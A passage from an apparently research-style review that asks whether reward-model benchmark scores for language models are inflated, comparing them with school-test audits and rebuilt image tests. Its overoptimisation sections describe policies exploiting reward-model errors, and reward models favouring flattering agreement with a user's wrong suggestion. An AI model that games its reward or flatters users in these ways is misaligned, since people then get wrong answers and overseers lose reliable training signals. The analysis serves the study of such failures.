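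The reward models could have learned some of these biases from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated response was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, while their RewardBench scores hardly changed, so RewardBench seems to detect these biases poorly.

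Newer reward models can err in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* tested grade-school mathematics answers and found that several recent models penalised correct answers for being long, sometimes enough to rank a shorter wrong answer higher. An older model did the reverse. The same study tested the simplest form of flattery, agreement with the user, by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. The five models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

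Length alone probably does not explain the poor transfer between the helpfulness sets. The preferred response is longer in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs and 56% of pairs in each of the other two sets, so always choosing the longer response would be about equally accurate on all three. In the harmlessness sets, the preferred response is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs, so a reward model that learned to favor length from helpfulness data would be much less accurate there.

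### Different judgment or different preferences

These comparisons all treat the labels in the second data set as correct. But people who label different data sets may want different things, and a reward model that has learned one group's preferences should then produce rankings that conflict with the other group's labels. David Grissmer made much the same objection to judging Texas schools by a test that did not follow the state's curriculum.

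*Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides some evidence of such differences. It compared the traits that annotators rewarded in PRISM and two other collections. Most traits mattered to a similar degree in all three, but annotators of general chatbot arena data did not favour polite responses as the others did, and had almost no preference for less harmful ones.

A rough calculation shows how large the differences would have to be. On Anthropic Helpful, the Llama model trained on that set scores 72.6% and the one trained on HelpSteer3 scores 61.0%. Suppose that both are equally good judges by their own annotators' standards, and that the two groups of annotators would give opposite labels to a share d of the pairs. If the second model's errors are unrelated to where the groups disagree, its accuracy would be

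0.726 × (1 − d) + 0.274 × d = 0.610

which gives a d of about 0.26. The two groups would have to disagree on a quarter of the pairs, beyond the ordinary noise that already holds the first model down to 72.6%. That seems high for two data sets about helpfulness, but nobody in the study had both groups label the same pairs, so it remains possible.

Differing preferences explain the harmlessness results less easily. The Llama model trained on RAIL scores 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, higher than the 89.3% of the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RAIL, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scores 81.2%, ten points below the model trained on RAIL. The Qwen models show the same pattern. If the two groups of annotators wanted opposite things, the model trained on RAIL should not score higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on that dataset. More likely, the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF judges responses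 poorly, although RAIL's labels may also depend on criteria that PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs never test.

### Stating the preference in the prompt

A benchmark can separate preference from judgment by telling the reward model what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does this with 1,097 items. Each item has four responses to the same request, which differ in how formal, concise, technical, objective and well organised they are. It also has four prompts, each making a different response the right one. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

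To score better than chance on this test, a reward model has to change its ranking of the four responses to suit the prompt. A model that always ranks them in the same order picks the same one for every prompt and is right one time in four. In pairwise comparisons, the right response wins all three when it is the model's first choice, two when it is the second, one when it is the third and none when it is the last, for a total of 6 out of 12, or 50%.

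The best reward model, an 8B model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, ranked the right response above a wrong one 70.0% of the time and picked it out of all four 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose language model, did about equally well when asked to rank the responses (69.8% and 49.3%). So reward models adjust to what the user asks for, but they often fail to, and differing tastes among annotators don't explain the failures in this test.

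Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt. The Skywork model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases, and Qwen3-235B did so in 16%. If the paraphrases mean the same thing, a change in ranking from one wording to another cannot reflect a change in preference either.

Some of RMGAP's labels may be wrong, so even a perfect judge might not reach 100%. Language models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts, and other language models did most of the checking, though people inspected a fifth of the items. The items also vary only in style, whereas the annotators of HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful may have disagreed about substance.

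Researchers could try the same approach on the data sets that Le and colleagues used, by adding the Anthropic annotators' standards to each prompt and retesting the model trained on HelpSteer3. If its accuracy rose from 61% to near 73%, differing preferences would explain most of the gap. If its accuracy stayed low, the result would be harder to interpret, because even the best reward models on RMGAP often fail to follow a preference stated in the prompt.

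## Benchmark scores and the policies trained with them

Developers can also audit a reward model by training a policy with it, or using it to choose among a policy's responses, and then judging the results independently. If a newer reward model really judges responses better than an older one, a policy trained with it should be better than a policy trained the same way with the older one. This test doesn't use benchmark pairs, so exploiting a data set's quirks can't improve a reward model's result. However, each reward model needs its own training run and evaluation, so most studies cover only a handful.

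### Nine policies in Chatbot Arena

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran an early test of this kind with nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, most of them from users of Chatbot Arena, and each reward model scored all the responses. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen one in a preference pair, and a response from a random rank became the rejected one. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones without further use of the reward model. The resulting policies differed only in which reward model had picked their training pairs.

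Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing answers from these policies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on difficult prompts from an earlier set of Chatbot Arena votes, as listed in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score of its policy |
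|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B, version 0.1 | 62.4 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.1 | 56.6 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3 | 1172 |

Among these reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. The two Skywork models, which score 93.8 and 92.5 on RewardBench, produced policies that voters liked no better than the original Llama model. ArmoRM, which scores 90.4, produced a somewhat better one. The differences between policies are modest, since a 44-point gap means the better policy wins about 56% of votes.

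The votes measured the policies fairly precisely. The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and each has a standard error of about 5, so their reliability is about 0.92, compared with 0.38 for recent NAEP changes. But this reliability accounts only for noise in the votes. Frick and colleagues trained one policy per reward model, and a second run might have produced a policy with a different score. They also chose reward models that scored well on RewardBench, and a correlation over nine models with similar scores can easily be negative by chance.

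The researchers used the policies to validate their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It has 16,038 pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena users and 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Accuracy on the human-labelled pairs was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores, and the paper reports an overall correlation of 0.77. That figure is probably somewhat too high. The researchers compared 74 combinations of measures and subject areas on only nine reward models, so the highest correlations are partly due to chance. The benchmark pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website.

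The 27B Skywork model was the least accurate of the nine on the hard prompts and on PPE's checkable answers, so its high RewardBench score did not carry over to ordinary chatbot responses. That could explain why the policy trained with it was weak, but it doesn't explain the results for the 8B Skywork model, which ranked third on the hard prompts and produced an equally weak policy, or for OffsetBias, which ranked eighth and produced one of the better policies.

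Other developers noticed the same problem. Alibaba's Qwen team wrote in its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) that a higher score on reward model benchmarks does not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that tuning a reward model to one benchmark can make it worse on others. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chatbot answers, and that the largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, produced the best policy.

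### Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in two uses, the first of which was best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, code and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. The quality of the picks correlated strongly with RewardBench 2 scores (0.87), partly because the 113 models' scores ranged widely.

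For the second use, the researchers trained the same policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that, unlike DPO, uses the reward model throughout training. They did this with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
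| Trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different model family, or Skywork data only | 5 | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, it is −0.72. Neither figure describes the data well, because how well a policy did depended mainly on which group its reward model belonged to. In the first group, a difference of 19 points on RewardBench 2 made no visible difference to the policy. The reward models in the third group scored higher on average but trained worse policies. They had either started from a different version of Llama than the policy or been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO.

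The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, made the best picks of all 17 in the best-of-16 test, but training with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. When Malik and colleagues loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the third group still lagged. They did not establish the cause of this pattern.

The 17 include the three runs, described earlier, that differed only in training data, so there are now four results for each.

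| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 78.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

The Skywork run beat the Tulu run on both benchmarks, but its best-of-16 picks were 4.4 points worse and its PPO policy was 1.0 point worse. The PPO difference could be chance, because another reward model trained with the same data and settings as the Tulu run produced a policy that scored 60.3, a difference of 0.8 points. Those two matching reward models differed by only 0.6 points in best-of-16, so the 4.4-point loss is harder to attribute to chance.

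The Skywork run's benchmark gains could be real despite that loss. They were in the Focus and Safety domains. None of the seven best-of-16 tests measures safety, and Malik and colleagues say the tests do not directly capture the skill that Focus measures. The Skywork run was less accurate on Factuality, the domain that best predicted best-of-16 results. The PPO prompts also came from the Tulu mix, which gave reward models trained on that mix an advantage.

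### Correlations over six or seven reward models

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing the better response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) used two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train separate Qwen3-8B policies with PPO. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), and rewards rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B also improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

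Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for a bad reason, such as its bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, compare each reward model's reasons with reference reasons, which Gemini had itself written or compiled from human comments. They then counted a verdict only if the reasons matched too:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons)

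This gives 0.747 × (1 − 0.590), or 31%, for RRM-32B and 0.741 × (1 − 0.400), or 44%, for Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, the quality of the trained policies had a correlation of 0.37 with accuracy and 0.95 with fidelity.

The paper does not report how many reward models these correlations cover, but it describes seven. The contrast between the accuracy and fidelity correlations depends heavily on RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but produced a disastrous policy. The published results for the other six give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Two of those six were also trained to match reference reasons, which is what fidelity measures.

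When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further, rewarding only correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its fidelity, which measures whether it gives the right reasons, fell from 44.5% to 40.1%. The policy trained with it barely changed (59.4 on average, against 59.1). When the reward also required the right reasons, the model reached 76.3% accuracy and 54.0% fidelity, and its policy scored 61.7.

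In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score and compared that ranking with the ranking of the policies' results. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. They present this as an improvement over two older sets of personalised pairs, which reached 0.14 at best. But a random ordering of six models would give a rank correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

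Again, one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, accounts for most of the difference. It ranked last on the benchmark but second in both uses, and without it the rank correlations are 0.70 and 0.90. On questions about art and entertainment it chose the right answer only 48.5% of the time, yet PPO with it more than doubled the policy's score, from 0.12 to 0.30. The policy had only half a billion parameters and may have had basic faults that training with even a crude reward model could correct, whereas each benchmark pair contains two well-written answers.

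The PPO results were also erratic. Training with the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered it on society and culture questions from 0.14 to 0.02. Ma and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the original policy, which makes such collapses more likely.

The table gives a rough 95% interval for each correlation.

| Benchmark measure | Use | Reward models | Correlation | Interval |
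|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| RewardBench 2, no reversed labels | PPO | 14 | −0.72 | −0.90 to −0.31 |
| HelpSteer3 accuracy | PPO | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3 fidelity | PPO | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Personalized RewardBench (ranks) | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.7 to 0.9 |
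| Personalized RewardBench (ranks) | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.7 to 0.9 |

Only the best-of-16 figure for RewardBench 2 is precise. The results with six or seven reward models are consistent with almost any relationship between accuracy and training outcomes.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also found weak correlations in a more systematic experiment, which trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. ArmoRM stood in for human judgment when measuring the reward models' accuracy and scoring the policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every policy and negative in some settings. Disagreement between two sets of annotators can't explain this, because both measures came from ArmoRM.

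### Overoptimisation

An accurate reward model can still train a bad policy, partly because the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. A benchmark contains a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training generates new ones and shifts towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. If a reward model is right about 95% of ordinary pairs but gives very high scores to answers that repeat the question three times, the policy may learn to repeat the question.

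In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Repeated human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Policies optimised against larger proxies, or proxies with more training data, generally reached higher gold scores.

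For best-of-N, they found that the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected responses are from the policy's usual output. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or N of about 150. Best-of-16 has a d of about 1.35, so the gain would still be rising with this proxy.

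This may help explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-16 results better than training results. When a reward model chooses among only 16 ordinary responses, its worst mistakes have little chance to affect the result. This protection is incomplete, since Frick and colleagues found that many reward models picked worse answers to a set of programming problems as the number of candidates grew towards 32.

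In *R-Align*'s RRM-32B run, rewards rose while the policy deteriorated, as in the gold reward model experiment. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a milder case in which a 7B reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while a 72B model kept lengths much more stable. Average accuracy is a poor measure of such weaknesses. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, a reward model's results in its weakest subject areas predicted its policy's score better than its average did. Frick and colleagues attribute this to policies exploiting any weak area.

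### Low variance and harmless errors

A reward model can also fail by making training too slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a policy learns more slowly when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Accuracy cannot detect this because it measures only whether the reward model ranks responses correctly, not how far apart their scores are.

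Shang and colleagues use a simplified policy that makes the reason easy to see. The policy keeps one number for each possible response, and a higher number makes that response more likely. Training changes the number for response y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y, r(y) is its score, and V is the average score of the policy's responses. If every score is close to the average, all these changes are close to zero.

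Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses.

| Response | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 wrongly ranks B above A, so its accuracy is only 67%. But at the start of training, the policy's true quality rises about 60 times as fast with model 2, because model 2 sharply penalises C. With unlimited training, model 1 would lead to A and model 2 to the slightly worse B, but real training runs stop long before that.

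A developer could fix the problem in this example by multiplying all of model 1's scores by 50. Rescaling would not help if a reward model's scores were close together only for the responses that one policy generates. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly, whatever its benchmark score.

Shang and colleagues also showed that some errors do no harm and others help. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because π(y) is close to zero. A wrong score that is still below the policy's average score usually doesn't matter either, since training makes that response less likely anyway.

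Reward model errors can help when a policy would otherwise get stuck on a mediocre response. Suppose the best response has a true value of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a value of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a value of −1. The average value is −0.62. With accurate scores, the logit for the best response rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the logit for the mediocre one rises at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284. The policy moves quickly towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves towards the best one instead.

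The researchers used this to define a modified accuracy measure that does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4. The theory explains why ordinary accuracy predicts training results poorly, but it has not yet produced a measure that predicts them well.

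### Poor policies and inflated scores

A poor policy is weak evidence by itself that the reward model's score is inflated. A policy can turn out badly even if the reward model judges responses as well as its score suggests. The policy may have exploited a rare flaw in the reward model. The reward model may have given the policy's responses nearly equal scores, or it may come from a different model family than the policy. The training run may also have gone wrong.

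Best-of-N with a small N can help separate these causes because it depends only on which response scores highest, not on the margins, and gives the policy little opportunity to exploit flaws. The reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 made excellent best-of-N selections but trained a poor policy, so probably its judgment was sound and the problem was a mismatch with that policy. The 27B Skywork model is a more plausible case of inflation because it also did badly on ordinary chatbot responses. The main evidence is still its low accuracy on new pairs, and the poor policy adds only a little.

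A good policy does not rule out an inflated score either. In Malik and colleagues' first group, reward models that scored 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2 trained equally good policies. If a developer had raised a score from 50 to 69 entirely by fitting the benchmark, the policy might have been just as good.

Confirming small differences between policies also takes repeated runs. In Malik and colleagues' results, two pairs of reward models had identical data and settings, but the policies trained with them differed by 0.8 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other. This suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points between runs, though two pairs are too few for a reliable estimate. If it is right, detecting a real difference of one point would take about five runs for each reward model.

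Training a policy can reveal reward model flaws that no fixed set of pairs contains, because training steers the policy toward them. Lai and colleagues could not have predicted the collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B from the reward model's accuracy on any of three benchmarks. A developer about to train a policy needs to know about such flaws even if the reward model's benchmark score isn't inflated.

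## How often gains carry over

Gains on a heavily used test can also carry over almost completely. The clearest examples come from older machine-learning tests that researchers rebuilt from scratch years after developers began tuning models on the originals.

### Rebuilt machine-learning tests

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. Throughout the 2010s, researchers used them to compare image classifiers (programs that name the object in a picture), and many tuned their classifiers on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for each collection, using the same image sources and labelling instructions as the original. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

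All the classifiers scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their ranking hardly changed, and the differences between their scores grew.

| | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a VGG network | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet, best classifier | 82.9 | 72.2 |

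Later classifiers' scores generally dropped less on the new images than earlier classifiers' scores did. Inflation should have had the opposite effect, because developers of later classifiers had had more chances to fit the original images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the classifiers scored almost the same as they had on the original ImageNet images.

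The CIFAR-10 gain in the table is 5.4 points on the old test and 10.6 on the new one. Points are harder to gain close to 100%, so the ratio of these gains, nearly 200%, overstates transfer. One remedy is to convert each accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. On this scale the CIFAR-10 gain is 0.67 on the old test and 0.66 on the new one, and the ImageNet gain is 0.79 and 0.74. Transfer was therefore about 99% for CIFAR-10 and 94% for ImageNet.

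Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, splits each contest's test set into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while the private part decides the winner and serves as a ready-made second test. Contestants never see the answers to either part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions.

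In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points of zero, and each was the higher score about equally often. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had a non-random split, and the other four had very small test sets or data from only seven people. Overfitting among the best submissions was typically under 1 point. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public scores as a remarkably good guide to the private ranking. Roelofs and colleagues did not study rankings, because nearly tied submissions change places by chance.

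GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, is more like a reward model benchmark because its answers are public. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. They matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about as many new problems (4.4) as old ones (4.1), so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain lower scores on GSM1k.

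Some language models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8k. Most of the Phi and Mistral models dropped, while the strongest models of the time hardly changed. Because the drops were so uneven, two models with similar GSM8k scores could easily rank in a different order on GSM1k. Still, most of the measured ability was real. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but solved over half of the new problems, so about 90% of its score carried over.

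Zhang and colleagues found that models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. They suspect that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark or chose checkpoints by score. One of the models with the largest drops was trained using a reward model, which may have passed on correct reasoning for GSM8k problems.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) isolate the effect of selection by score in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks, with eight types of model for each task. For each type they chose training settings, such as the learning rate, either on separate validation data or directly on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised scores by an average of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on RTE, a small language test. The advantage disappeared on the 2,000 rebuilt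 CIFAR-10 images, although a difference of 0.1 points would be hard to detect with so few.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three tasks, and two adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. When they tuned only one model on the test set and its rivals without it, that model overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of model type and task. Even within a single project, further search by validation score does not always lead to a worse choice on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that about 60% of tuning runs showed no such overtuning.

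### Agreement between reward model benchmarks

Reward model benchmarks often agree poorly with one another. The Skywork-Reward-V2 report (Liu et al.) gives correlations between seven of them. Wang notes in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, the part of PPE that uses Chatbot Arena users' votes, is only 0.03. The correlation is almost the same when calculated from the published scores of the 24 earlier open reward models.

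| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 0.87 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers a program can check | 0.47 |
| JudgeBench | Right and wrong answers to hard questions | 0.40 |
| RM-Bench | Correctness despite differences in style | 0.39 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 tasks | 0.16 |
| PPE Preference | Votes by Chatbot Arena users | 0.04 |

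The last correlation depends heavily on one reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which ties for first place on RewardBench 2 and comes last on PPE Preference. Without that model, the correlation is 0.31. Even with all 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4.

The choice of models matters even more. Across the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models, the correlation between the same two benchmarks is 0.93. These models share most of their training data and differ mainly in size and base model, so the stronger ones do better on both. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that two safety measures for AI agents had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

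General language model benchmarks on the same subject agree more closely. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports that Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, ranges from about 0.62 for some pairs of mathematics tests to 0.85 for two reasoning tests. If scores are normally distributed, these values correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.83 and 0.97.

Test format alone can reduce agreement between model rankings. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with those of HELM, another evaluation project, on the same benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four that scored free-form answers by exact match, where differences in prompting affected how models worded them. The two projects had only three models in common, so these averages are rough.

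Reward model rankings can also change on new subjects. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on counselling dialogues. In each pair, the right response came from a real or simulated therapy case, and the wrong one contained a subtle fault, such as not listening to the client. Skywork's 26M model came 14th of 16, behind four Skywork models trained on the same pairs but built on Qwen3. It beat the largest of those four by 5.9 points on RewardBench 2 but trailed it by 10.6 points on the counselling pairs. However, counselling is far from anything in RewardBench 2. The right and wrong responses also came from different writers, so a preference for one writing style could account for much of the reversal.

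*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) studies social bias in 24 models and calls benchmark rank a coarse proxy for it at best. RewardBench rank tracked only the kinds of bias that recent model families had addressed.

### Why a correlation is not a transfer rate

A correlation of 0.03 does not mean that 3% of a gain transfers. It measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope. The slope, which shows how much audit scores differ for each point of difference on the benchmark, is

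slope = correlation × (spread of audit scores / spread of benchmark scores)

The correlation between benchmark and audit scores does not measure how much of a gain carries over. If five models score 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 on a benchmark and 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 on an audit, the correlation is perfect, but each 5-point gain on the benchmark comes with only a 1-point gain on the audit. A gain can also carry over in full when the correlation is near zero. This happens if a new training method raises every model's score by 5 points on both tests and the models' scores on the two tests are otherwise unrelated.

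Skywork's models resemble the second case. From the 8B model of the first series (version 0.2) to the 26M model, scores rose by 12.3 points on RewardBench 2 and 15.1 on PPE Preference, even though the two benchmarks hardly correlate among earlier models. This does not prove the gain was real, because PPE was already public.

As with the Texas schools, a correlation does not show inflation that is equal everywhere. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, tuning on the test set raised all eight RTE scores without changing their order. Likewise, reardon and colleagues had to estimate the average gap between state and NAEP gains separately from the correlation between those gains.

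### The cases compared

The table brings together the main comparisons of gains. The units and comparisons differ, so an average of the percentages would mean little.

| Case | Pressure on the first test | Audit | Gain on first test | Gain on audit | Share transferred | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City district, mathematics, 1987–90 | Published school scores | Test the district had dropped | 6 months | None | About 0% | Different content |
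| Texas, fourth-grade reading, white students | School ratings, staff pay | NAEP | 0.31 SD | 0.13 SD | 42% | NAEP covers less of the state curriculum |
| New York, eighth-grade mathematics | School accountability | NAEP | Nearly 7 times the NAEP gain | – | 14% | Different years and scales |
| States with comparable tests, 2009–24 | School accountability | NAEP | 0.060 SD | 0.014 SD | 23% | NAEP covers less of the state curriculum |
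| CIFAR-10, VGG to best classifier | Published results | Rebuilt test | 5.4 points | 10.6 points | About 99% | Unequal difficulty |
| ImageNet, AlexNet to best classifier | Published results | Rebuilt test | 26.4 points | 28.2 points | About 94% | Unequal difficulty |
| RewardBench, Starling to INF-ORM | Leaderboard | RewardBench 2 | 14.3 points | 31.0 points | No clear shortfall | Audit has similar items |
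| Skywork data instead of Tulu data | Leaderboard | RewardBench 2 | 8.3 points | 5.8 points | About 60% of the rate for both data sets combined | Audit labels favour Tulu |
| The same two runs | Leaderboard | Best-of-16 | 8.3 points | −4.4 points | None | Audit leaves out safety |
| Skywork flagship against version 0.2 | Public benchmarks | Reworded JudgeBench | 20.8 points | 13.0 points | 63% | Chance |
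| Skywork flagship against 26M model | Public benchmarks | Reworded JudgeBench | 5.8 points | −3.2 points | None | Chance |
| Training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic Helpful | None, but same source as training data | UltraFeedback | 11.5 points | 2.0 points | 17% | Annotators' preferences differ |

Much of the difference between the school rows and the image rows may be due to the kind of audit used. A rebuilt test copies the original's sources, format and labelling rules, so it can detect that a model has learned particular items but not that it depends on the format. The parallel form in the 1991 district study had the same limitation. NAEP was a different test, so it could detect both, but its different content also made gains appear to carry over less.

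### Conditions that go with poor transfer

Publishing test items makes inflation possible, but how much occurs depends on what developers do with them. Kaggle hides its answers, and overfitting there was small. GSM8k's answers are public, and some models lost up to 8 points on new problems. In Texas and New York, teachers could study old test questions. ImageNet's answers were public, but gains on it still carried over. Zhang and colleagues also cite models that trained on a few GSM8k problems and showed no noticeable drop.

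The evidence is strongest for gains that depend on a fixed format, because researchers changed the format directly. Moving the boxes in RewardBench's mathematics pairs lowered one reward model's score by 22 points. Removing the repeated letters from JudgeBench lowered the score of Skywork's flagship by 9 points more than that of the most closely related model. Students in the 1991 district also did worse on a matched test with other kinds of questions.

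**Undisclosed training data.** Outsiders cannot check undisclosed training data for overlap with a benchmark. Wang compares the result to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and honest sellers eventually leave. Secrecy does not inflate a score by itself, however. The first Skywork data set was public and overlapped with RewardBench, yet removing most of the overlap did not lower the scores.

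**Selection by score.** On its own, choosing among a few dozen training settings usually adds a point or two at most to the benchmark score, and less on a large test set. Selecting training data by benchmark score may add much more, because it can change what the model learns. The Skywork data raised scores on Focus and Safety but lowered them on Factuality, although nobody knows how much of this pattern came from choosing data by benchmark score.

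These conditions usually occur together, and the number of cases is too small to separate their effects. Skywork's flagship met all four.

### Which cases researchers study

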